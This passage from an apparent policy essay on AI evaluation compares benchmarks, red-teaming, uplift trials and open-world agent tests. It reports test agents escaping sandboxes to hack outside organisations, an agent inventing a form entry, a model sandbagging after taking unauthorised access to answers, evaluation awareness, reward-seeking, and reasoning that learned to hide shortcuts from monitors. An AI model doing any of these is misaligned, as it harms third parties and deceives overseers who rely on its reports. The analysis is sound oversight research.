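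Some of this auditing now takes less human work. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model holds long conversations with the model being tested, simulating its users and tools. Another model reads the transcripts and scores them for worrying behavior. A researcher writes the opening instructions, but the auditing model chooses what to try next. Tools like this could make open-ended testing much more common, although an auditing model may still miss things that a human specialist would notice.

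Counting the tests in a system card doesn't show how a company divides its effort between benchmarks and open-ended methods. A benchmark that takes an afternoon may fill a row of a table, while a month of red-teaming may get one paragraph. Companies also choose what to publish, and some publish very little. Cards from Anthropic and OpenAI can show that these two leading companies still use open-ended methods, but not what other companies do.

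Open-world evaluations are another sign that evaluation work is growing outside benchmarks. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton study of reliability, also led the 2026 paper on open-world evaluations that NAAIMES cites. These researchers, at least, have worked on both better benchmarks and messier tests, and experience with one may well have helped with the other.

Demand for clear results may also change open-ended and human studies without replacing them. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) reports that uplift studies increasingly inform decisions about AI. Researchers running these studies have begun to develop standard task libraries and record which version of their test software they used. This should make the studies easier to compare, but it could also discourage researchers from designing a new task when an unusual threat calls for one.

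### How much could regulation explain?

Benchmarks dominated AI research well before governments began regulating AI models, so regulators did not make them popular. Image-recognition researchers competed on the ImageNet dataset from 2010, and language researchers had shared test suites by 2018.

Government did play a part earlier, by funding research. In the mid-1980s DARPA, the US defense research agency, began to fund speech recognition in a new way. Competing teams tested their systems on shared data, and the agency now called NIST scored the results. Previous work had lost support partly because critics couldn't tell real progress from an impressive demonstration. This fits Porter's argument that people turn to numbers when they don't trust one another's judgment, though here the distrust came from a funder rather than a regulator.

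Researchers and companies would have reasons to like benchmarks even if there were no AI laws. Once somebody has paid to build a benchmark, other teams can run it cheaply. A new benchmark is also convenient to publish as an academic paper, which later teams will cite when they use the test. Companies can advertise a high score in a launch announcement more effectively than a report of 40 hours of failed attacks.

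Governments have asked for more than standardized tests. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-teaming results, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The EU's code now requires open-ended testing. But Anthropic published its first alignment assessment before the code was final and before the AI Act's duties applied, so regulation doesn't fully explain the growth of open-ended work.

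The most useful evidence that open-ended work is being displaced would be a fall in the hours or money evaluators spend on it, but institutes and developers don't appear to publish those figures. There don't seem to be documented cases of specialists leaving red teams to run required tests, or of a team dropping a project because it wouldn't produce a score. It is also unclear whether required tests have taken up the days before a release that outside testers once used for exploring. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that open-ended work hasn't declined, because companies have little reason to announce that they have cut back on looking for problems.

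Comparing the United States, the EU and China doesn't settle whether regulation has moved evaluation work toward automated benchmarks. In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary and state laws leave the choice of tests to companies. The EU requires several methods at once. China has the strongest official demand for fixed tests, so any displacement of other evaluation work should be easiest to find there, but Chinese companies publish so few safety results that outsiders can't tell what their researchers have stopped doing.

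Regulation and official guidance could still explain some narrower changes. Governments can influence which dangers get a benchmark, as they did with chemistry, and which methods new testing firms adopt. An experienced red team doesn't need guidance from NAAIMES, but a new firm might build its whole business around the only method with official instructions. The number of automated tests would then rise without anyone abandoning open-ended work, although some of those new firms might have taken up red-teaming if the first guide had been about that.

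NIST's draft on uplift offers a way to check this. If official guidance strongly affects newcomers, their use of uplift studies should grow more after the final version appears than their use of methods that still have no guide. If they keep choosing benchmarks, cost is probably the better explanation, since a trial with 150 volunteers is expensive even with excellent instructions.

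## What does open-ended testing find that fixed tests miss, and what does it cost?

A trial with 150 volunteers is worth its price to a regulator only if it can give a different answer from a cheaper test. In biology, such a trial did. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark of practical laboratory questions. But when researchers put novices in a real laboratory, those with AI were no more likely to complete the main tasks than those without it. An official who saw only the benchmark score might conclude that anyone with a chatbot had an expert's help in making a virus.

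### Biology on paper and at the bench

Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Just ten people answered all the written questions, and another 47 did the programming tasks.

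The $1.9 million laboratory trial tested whether this advantage carries over to physical work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the filters against misuse turned off. They worked on five laboratory tasks related to making a virus, without a teacher or written instructions. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

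The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect, but it can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect as large as a doubling of the odds. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

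Part of the gap between benchmark and laboratory results probably arises because experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and relevant facts, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Some laboratory skills are also easier to learn by watching. People with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Among people with AI, belief that it was helping fell between the second and eighth weeks, while people without it grew more confident that it would have helped.

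The trial could also understate the danger. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A more practiced user, or one with a newer model, might do much better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. The later retest with an AI agent showed that RAND's hacking trial had the same weakness. A regulator could therefore overestimate a technology's risk by relying on a benchmark, or underestimate it by relying on a trial.

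### An app store as a test site

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmarks alone can overstate or understate what AI systems can do. If a task is precise enough for software to grade, developers can also train models to do it, so scores may rise faster than real usefulness. An agent can also fail a benchmark because it hits a usage limit or a CAPTCHA, even if it could do everything else.

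To see what an agent could do outside a benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues asked one based on Claude Opus 4.6 to publish a simple iPhone app on Apple's App Store. They gave it a Mac and several online accounts. In about 45 minutes, it built a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, filled in Apple's forms and submitted the app for review. Apple approved the app ten days later.

The researchers had to step in five times. Four of these interventions were due to Apple's rules or a software crash, and a benchmark might have counted them as failures. The fifth came when the agent lost track of a login the researchers had already given it.

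A benchmark that recorded only whether Apple published the app would have missed two faults in the agent's work. Kapoor and colleagues found from the agent's logs that it had invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for one. The app also has a sound switch that does nothing. The researchers told Apple about their results four weeks before publishing them, because app stores may soon receive large numbers of submissions from agents.

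The experiment cost about $1,000. The agent spent only $25 of that building and submitting the app, and nearly all the rest checking whether Apple had replied. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic spent about $20,000 having agents write a C compiler (a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run). At $1,000 per attempt, a benchmark of 200 such tasks with five attempts at each would cost $1 million.

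It's hard to tell from a single attempt how reliable an agent is, because an agent that succeeds only one time in ten might happen to succeed on that attempt. Kapoor and colleagues accept that open-world evaluations can't rank models and that two groups running similar evaluations may get results that can't be compared. Human help also makes it harder to tell how much the agent did by itself.

### How far can a better fixed test go?

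A fixed test can reveal more if evaluators stop relying on a single average score. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers ran each model six times on every question and used the results to estimate how often it would get all 16 answers right if given each variant in a group four times.

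The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on a stricter measure, when every answer had to be right. Small differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries (91.2% compared with 97.8%) and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure (63.0% compared with 92.4%).

The stricter score depends on both how many mistakes a model makes and how they are distributed. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been spread randomly across the questions, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70% of the time. It did much better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong.

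The researchers kept only questions that at least one leading model had got wrong, so these scores don't show how often models fail at easy tasks in general. The stricter measure would also be hard for people. Individual human testers answered about 91% of the original questions correctly. If their errors fell at random, someone with that accuracy would get 16 in a row right about 21% of the time.

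*Humanity's First Exam* also shows how much a score can depend on capability elicitation. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% on the stricter measure when it answered without first reasoning step by step, and 44.7% at a high reasoning setting. More reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 35.3% to 67.6% but made almost no difference to Gemini 4 Neon's. It generally helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures. Tools can affect scores as much, as Booz Allen found when it gave Claude Sonnet 5 a harness. If a regulator fixes the questions but not the reasoning budget and tools, a company can get very different scores from the same model.

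Building a sound benchmark takes expert judgment too. After testing their questions on people, Kelly and colleagues checked the remaining 251 groups of questions and threw out 115, for reasons such as ambiguous wording or a wrong reference answer. Not every benchmark gets such a thorough check. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known benchmark of very hard academic questions. It found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers, so a model that answered those questions correctly would lose marks.

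Kelly and colleagues got their first ideas from model mistakes that ordinary users had posted on social media, so this benchmark began with a kind of unplanned open-ended testing. Testers can now use it to check every new model for those mistakes with little effort. But it consists of single questions with definite answers, so it could not have revealed that an agent would invent a phone number to finish a form.

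### When test agents reach real systems

Realistic tests can harm people who never agreed to take part. According to OpenAI (2026), its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking requests and left off its usual safeguards to measure the most they could do.

The models were working on a fixed benchmark, ExploitGym, so this risk isn't limited to open-ended testing. A powerful agent with a difficult goal can be dangerous however evaluators plan to score it. A score alone is also not enough, since stolen answers could have raised the models' results if nobody had noticed the theft.

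OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces Claude's attacks on three outside organizations to a configuration mistake, which left the models with internet access although their instructions said they had none. Anthropic found the three incidents in six of the 141,006 test runs it examined. Someone reading 500 of those runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six.

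The British government's testers at AISI had a similar problem when they found that agents had taken 19 unapproved actions against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them what they were forbidden to do there, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI reported that the attempts failed and that it knew of no real-world harm, in a passage quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

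Better containment takes time. Anthropic stopped all its hacking evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, and OpenAI accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. Cutting off the internet would be safer, but some tests would then reveal less about what an agent does in the real world. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, couldn't have tested Apple's review process on a sealed network. They monitored the agent daily and relied on a rule that a person must approve each app's public release. They recommend that future tests add software that detects problems in real time.

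### Results depend on who looks

Anthropic's investigation also shows how much a finding can change when people look longer. In July the company described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a problem with the models' values, partly because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that reading in a later assessment, after its researchers had studied the records more closely, rerun parts of them with altered evidence and examined the models' internal workings. They concluded that the models had explained away signs that the internet was real and had pursued their task recklessly. They also found a fourth incident that the first search had missed.

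Anthropic's testing before release had found milder forms of this behavior but gave no warning that it could be this severe. The company's long alignment assessments include a lot of open-ended work, so open-ended testing can still miss what matters. Anthropic has since built repeatable tests based on the incidents. In a simulation of the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts what models would do outside it.

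Comparing one red team's results with another's is harder still. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* cites a 2025 argument by Chouldechova and colleagues that comparisons of attack success rates often lack a sound basis. It quotes their finding that "measurement choices, not attack quality, often drive the reported differences." Suppose each attempt to get a harmful answer works 5% of the time. A team that tries each request once will report a success rate of about 5%, while a team that tries each request ten times and counts it as a success if any attempt works will report about 40% for the same model. The teams could also disagree about which answers are harmful.

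A regulator who compared those two figures might wrongly conclude that one company's model was eight times as dangerous as another's. Fixing the number of attempts and the scoring rule would solve this part of the problem and still let the teams choose their own attacks, but it wouldn't correct for differences in skill.

### What does a clean result prove?

A red team that finds a dangerous behavior and can reproduce it has shown that the model can behave that way under the test's conditions, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use.

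Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much a clean result, in which testers find nothing harmful, should change someone's mind. Let q1 be the chance that one trial would produce a harmful result if the model were unsafe, and q0 the chance if its risk were acceptable. After n independent trials with no harmful result, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by

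((1 − q1)/(1 − q0))^n

For example, suppose a regulator starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable. Several of Kaur's illustrative cases then give these results:

| Test with no harmful result | q1 | q0 | Chance the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts, fairly common harm | 1% | 0.5% | 7% |
| 520 fixed prompts, rarer harm | 0.1% | 0.05% | 44% |
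| One red-team campaign that separates safe from unsafe models well | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| One red-team campaign that separates them poorly | 90% | 85% | 40% |

A benchmark of ordinary size can give good evidence about fairly common harms but almost none about rare ones. For a more than 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful response, an evaluator needs 299 prompts if the model responds harmfully to 1 in 100, and about 300,000 if it does so for 1 in 100,000. These numbers assume that prompts are independent, but many benchmarks include families of similar questions. With 25 similar prompts in each family and a modest correlation between them, 520 prompts could give only as much information as about 153 independent ones.

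A campaign's success rate against unsafe models (q1) matters less than the difference between that rate and its success rate against acceptable models (q0). The red team in the last row of the table would break nearly every unsafe model but also most acceptable ones, so a single failure is only weak evidence that a model is safe. A regulator can't tell from an advertised 90% success rate whether a team is the good one or the poor one.

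Each campaign also counts as only one trial. If an expert tries 100 attacks and bases each on the previous result, those attacks aren't independent, so the sample size is 1 instead of 100. A second trial would need a new team, or at least a search that doesn't build on the first.

Evaluators can estimate q1 by trying their method on a model that has the dangerous ability and counting how often they find it. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report the result. Estimating q0 is harder because someone has to decide which models are acceptable. If the model under test recognizes the evaluation and hides its abilities, the estimate of q1 will be too high. The formula can then make a clean result look more reassuring than it should.

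### Evidence that other people can check

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* proposes linking the strength of a safety claim to how much of the evidence others can examine. Authors who publish their prompts, code and scoring rules, so that anybody can repeat the test, could make a full-strength claim. If publication would be dangerous, they could show the material to a confidential panel and make a strong but qualified claim. If they could do neither, they could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

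The proposal concerns papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, but a regulator could use the same principle. Experts could then keep dangerous findings private without the public having to take every reassurance on trust. However, the strictest category would also cover claims that a model has crossed a danger threshold. That seems too cautious for a regulator, who should probably act on a credible warning before outsiders can check it, because waiting could do much more harm than a false alarm.

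Open-world evaluations fit the proposal less easily, because nobody can repeat Apple's review of the same app under the same conditions. Kapoor and colleagues released their logs so that others could at least check their interpretation. Most earlier evaluations of this kind lacked at least one basic safeguard, such as public logs or a record of when humans helped.

### Which decisions can each kind of evidence support?

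An official often has to act before anyone can run every kind of test. The evidence required should depend on the decision:

| Evidence | Decisions it can support | What it can't support alone |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores, with repeated runs and stated settings | Comparing models and choosing which ones need closer testing | Declaring that a rare, severe danger is absent |
| A dangerous behavior that another team can reproduce | Requiring a fix, delaying release or rejecting a claim that the model can't do it | Ranking models or predicting how often the behavior will occur |
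| A red-team campaign that finds nothing | Release, as one part of the case, if the team has shown that its method finds the danger in other models | Release, if nobody knows what the method can find |
| A human uplift trial | Judging how much particular models help a particular group of people | Ruling out danger from more skilled users or newer models |
| An open-world evaluation | Warning institutions to prepare for something agents can now do | Ranking models or estimating how reliably they succeed |

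Release decisions are the hardest because they usually depend on evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability. According to *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a low score is reassuring only if evaluators have thought of the relevant threats, got close to the most the model can do, and chosen test tasks that any model capable of the real harm would pass. If a model could cause the harm without being able to do those tasks, failing the test would prove little.

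Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers state and defend these assumptions, and to halt development if the defense is inadequate. They also doubt that anyone can yet show that a test has revealed everything a model can do by itself, so a strict version of their rule might stop most work on advanced models. A regulator could require the list of assumptions without the automatic halt, which would at least give outside experts specific claims to challenge.

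The amount of evidence needed also depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks a model is equally likely to be unsafe or acceptable, and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. By Kaur's calculation, clean results would have to reduce the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 prompts if an unsafe model does harm once in 100 prompts and an acceptable one half as often, but 92,097 if both rates are 100 times lower. Three clean campaigns by independent red teams would also be enough if each team had a 90% chance of breaking an unsafe model and only a 10% chance of breaking an acceptable one. For rare dangers, hiring three good teams may be more practical than writing tens of thousands of independent prompts, but the regulator would first need to make the teams measure and report how often they break unsafe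 and acceptable models.

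## Does a known test become easier to game?

Kaur's formula assumes that a clean result is representative of how a model behaves. That assumption is harder to defend when a company's right to sell a product depends on the result.

In the 1970s the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down once officials rely on them to control the economy. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of AI testing and safety, gives the popular version of Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most measures get worse by degrees, so this version is too strong if taken literally. A regulator needs to know how much a measure gets worse and why.

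Ulurmak and Kurban borrow four categories of failure from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. In regressional failures, picking the highest of several scores selects for luck as well as ability. In extremal failures, the link between scores and skill holds for ordinary models but breaks down among the highest scorers. In causal failures, someone raises the score without raising what it stands for. Good hackers tend to know security jargon, for example, but drilling a model in jargon won't make it a better hacker. In adversarial failures, someone manipulates the measure on purpose.

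Regressional failure is a selection effect in which high scores partly reflect luck, so it can mislead even an honest company. Testing with new questions will correct for luck, but deliberate cheating calls for inspections and penalties. Ulurmak and Kurban warn that the symptoms of a failure don't reveal its cause on their own, so a regulator shouldn't assume that a suspiciously good score is due to cheating.

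### Which score does the developer want?

A developer wants a high score on a safety test with a pass mark, such as China's test of chatbot answers. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the developer may want a low score, because a high one may bring extra duties or delay the launch.

| Test | Score the developer wants | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or quality test with a pass mark | High | Training on the questions, keeping the best of many attempts |
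| Dangerous-capability test that triggers duties | Low | Few attempts, weak tools, a small computing budget, a version of the model that refuses to cooperate |

If a high hacking score triggered duties, a developer trying to avoid them would only hurt itself by training its model on hacking questions. Under-elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that doesn't bring out its full ability, would work much better. For example, if a duty applied to any model that solved half the tasks, a developer might keep its model below the threshold by allowing one try per task instead of five.

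Companies can also want both a high and a low score on the same ability. Customers pay for models that are good at programming, and programming skill helps with hacking. A company that advertises its model's programming skill can't easily tell a regulator that the model is bad at hacking. This conflict does less to discourage gaming on tests of skills with no market, such as making chemical weapons.

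A model may respond to whether a test rewards high or low scores, without any instruction from its developer. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI describe a test their team gave to versions of the o3 model. In one variant, the team told them that scoring above a certain level would block the model's release. In the other, scoring below that level would block it. During training, reasoning about being in an evaluation increased significantly only in the first variant, where a model might gain from doing badly. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples on that variant, up from 1.7% at an earlier stage of training.

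### Training on the test

Contamination is often accidental, because developers train on huge amounts of internet text that includes benchmark questions. To measure its effect, researchers can write new questions of the same kind and difficulty, as Scale AI did in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). Some families of models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems than on the well-known ones, but the leading models showed little sign of a drop. So contamination can inflate scores, but the amount varies a lot between models.

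A developer can also tune a model to a style of question without seeing the exact test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website that rates models by having people compare two anonymous answers to their own prompts and vote for the better one. The researchers trained models on the same total amount of data but varied how much of it came from the Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks.

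That is a large gain from material that resembles the test but may not contain its questions. The agencies that prepare Chinese chatbots for their official assessment may be selling something similar. Replacing leaked questions with new ones in the same style would therefore not stop this kind of preparation.

### Keeping the best of many attempts

Singh and colleagues also found that some companies could test several unreleased models on the Arena and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this, and they also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on their opinion of the rules. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them.

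The margins of error overlapped, so the difference could easily be luck. But a company free to choose which score to publish would publish 1,069. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models scored between them.

It isn't clear how much companies gained from this. Singh and colleagues report their simulation results inconsistently: one passage gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and another gives about 50 from 20. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, argues that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. Its own simulation found negligible differences after 50 identical submissions. LMArena, the company that runs the Arena, says in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias disappears quickly as people cast new votes. If a developer had tested more than ten models at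 once, the company planned to mark the score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

New votes remove luck, but they don't remove a real difference between variants. Suppose each score has a random error of about 11 points, as the margins for the two identical models imply. Suppose also that the variants' true ratings typically differ from their average by 15 points. If all the errors follow a bell curve, the best of several variants will beat the average by these amounts:

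| Variants tested | Gain if the variants are identical | Gain if they differ | Gain left after many new votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 10 points | 7 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 29 points | 19 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 37 points | 24 points |

The gain from identical variants would fall to zero after many new votes, but the gain in the last column would remain because voters actually prefer the chosen variant. That variant might be a better model, or it might only have a style that Arena voters like.

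*Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that Meta's Maverick model rose to second place in April 2025, but users who tried it were confused because they didn't find it that good. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed slightly from the one it released, so the public was judging one model by another's score. Entering a different version is closer to manipulation than choosing the best candidate is.

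Willison objected that keeping scores unpublished encourages companies to game the ranking and withholds useful information. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. A regulator could adopt the same rules, but they would work only for tests it runs itself. A company can run a public benchmark privately as often as it likes and submit a model only when it expects to pass.

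### When a model recognizes the test

A model's awareness that it is being evaluated can distort a test even if the developer wants an honest result. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling the two apart and people scored 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

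OpenAI reported that during one stage of o3's training, the share of the model's responses to alignment tests that described the situation as an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training included no alignment tests, so the model didn't learn this by practicing on them. None of its responses to capability tests described the situation that way, but broader reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the model became more common on both kinds of test.

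Recognizing a test doesn't always improve a model's behavior, though it makes a good result less informative. In several of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 reasoned more about oversight as training went on but misbehaved about as often as before, or more often.

Later models show similar signs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which GPT-5.5 treated a choice between a user's wishes and a grader's as a test, then wrote the code the user wanted. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. They also cite an Anthropic report of a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the right answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

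Developers have begun to check for such behavior. The chemical and biological risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Publishing a test probably makes it easier for a model to recognize, since the questions and descriptions of their format can end up in training data. But a model can also detect that an unpublished scenario is artificial. None of these studies compared a published test with an equally realistic unpublished one, so they don't show how much easier publication makes a test to recognize.

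### Training a model to please its grader

Developers use reinforcement learning to make models more capable. A grader, usually software, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. So the model goes through a long series of tests before any regulator sees it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how this can spread habits that nobody meant to reward. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how traits spread through a population. A trait becomes more common if it tends to occur alongside success, even if it doesn't cause that success. In a simple simulation that rewarded only the quality of an action, a separate trait spread when it occurred with high quality and declined when it occurred with low quality. The trait couldn't spread if no action displayed it initially.

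A small reward advantage for answers written to impress the grader adds up over many rounds of training. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are of this kind and earn an average reward of 0.6, while the rest earn 0.5. If each round changes the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its reward, the share written to impress the grader will rise to 23% after one round and 61% after ten.

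Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a formal way to measure these pressures. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work in many settings, such as trying to work out what earns a reward.

That strategy differs from exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes "reward-hacking", doing something unintended that earns a high reward, from "reward-seeking", reasoning about what will earn a reward and acting on it. A reward-seeking model may notice that it could cheat on a programming task, decide that a grader would catch it, and solve the task honestly. A test would give this model the same mark as one that never considered cheating.

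Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell the two apart. They took versions of o3 from different points in its training, all before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that its grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Then they gave both copies a programming task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

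| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed its grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend across 14 programming tests, though its strength varied. They did not test the finished o3 here, and later safety training may have changed the result. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports a failed attempt to replicate the effect in Olmo 3, an open model.

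The experiment also suggests how a public standard could affect a model. Højmark and colleagues changed only what the two copies had read about their grader and other people's preferences. A government standard also describes what a grader rewards, and developers may include it in their training data. One published standard would make up a far smaller share of that data than the invented documents did, so its effect would probably be much weaker, and nobody appears to have measured it.

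### A measure that improved as the behavior got worse

In October 2026, Google described a small training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well as its answers (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The model could avoid part of the penalty by no longer writing about its shortcuts, so its written reasoning could stop being a meaningful sign of whether it took them.

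Over the course of the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest cheating rose by 26%, according to a passage of Google's full report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, silent ones roughly quadrupled and openly discussed ones fell by about 10%. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving.

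In a comparable run at Google, the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. This makes the penalty a much more convincing cause than training in general. But it was one small run, and not part of any model that Google released.

No regulator was involved in this, but a rule that penalized companies for suspicious passages in their models' reasoning could encourage them to train those passages away, with the same result. OpenAI may have run into a related problem. In a scenario that tempts a model to falsify records, o3's rate of misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between a late stage of its capability training and its release, and its rate of written reasoning about oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI doesn't yet know whether the model learned better motives or learned not to write down its reasoning about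 oversight.

### Car emissions tests

Car regulators have relied on fixed tests for much longer than AI evaluators have. For decades, European officials measured emissions in a laboratory by running a car on rollers through a set sequence of speeds. The last version of this test, the New European Driving Cycle, took about 20 minutes and covered 11 kilometers. Every carmaker knew in advance how fast the car would go at each second. American regulators used a different fixed sequence.

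In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on American roads with portable instruments. Two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit.

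Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars, but California's regulators kept testing and found little improvement. They and the federal Environmental Protection Agency refused to approve the company's next diesel models without an explanation. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted to using a "defeat device", software that recognized the test from clues such as speed, running time, air pressure and steering wheel position. The software ran the car's full pollution controls during the test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide had it, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

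A model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test would have much the same effect as a defeat device. Unlike Volkswagen's device, which engineers had to write, this behavior could develop in training without anyone intending it.

Fuel tests lost accuracy more gradually, and carmakers largely stayed within the law. The ICCT compared official figures with records from drivers and company fleets, and found that new European cars used about 9% more fuel than their official ratings in 2001 and about 42% more in 2016. The rules let carmakers prepare unusually light test cars, choose favorable tires and use generous tolerances.

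The official average for cars' carbon dioxide emissions fell 29% between 2001 and 2015, from about 170 grams per kilometer to 120. Adding 9% to the first figure and 42% to the second to estimate emissions in real driving gives roughly 185 and 170, a drop of only 8%. Most of the official reduction therefore didn't occur on the road.

The driving cycle had been public all along, so publication alone can't explain why the gap grew. But the stakes rose as more countries began to tax cars according to their official emissions and, in 2009, the EU set binding targets for carmakers, with fines for missing them.

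From September 2017, new models sold in the EU also had to pass a test on public roads for nitrogen oxides and fine particles. The rules limit conditions such as temperature, altitude and the mix of town and motorway driving, but they don't fix the route. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later cut this to about 1.5 times. Roadside measurements have since shown much lower emissions from newer diesels, although some cars still pollute heavily in conditions the test doesn't cover.

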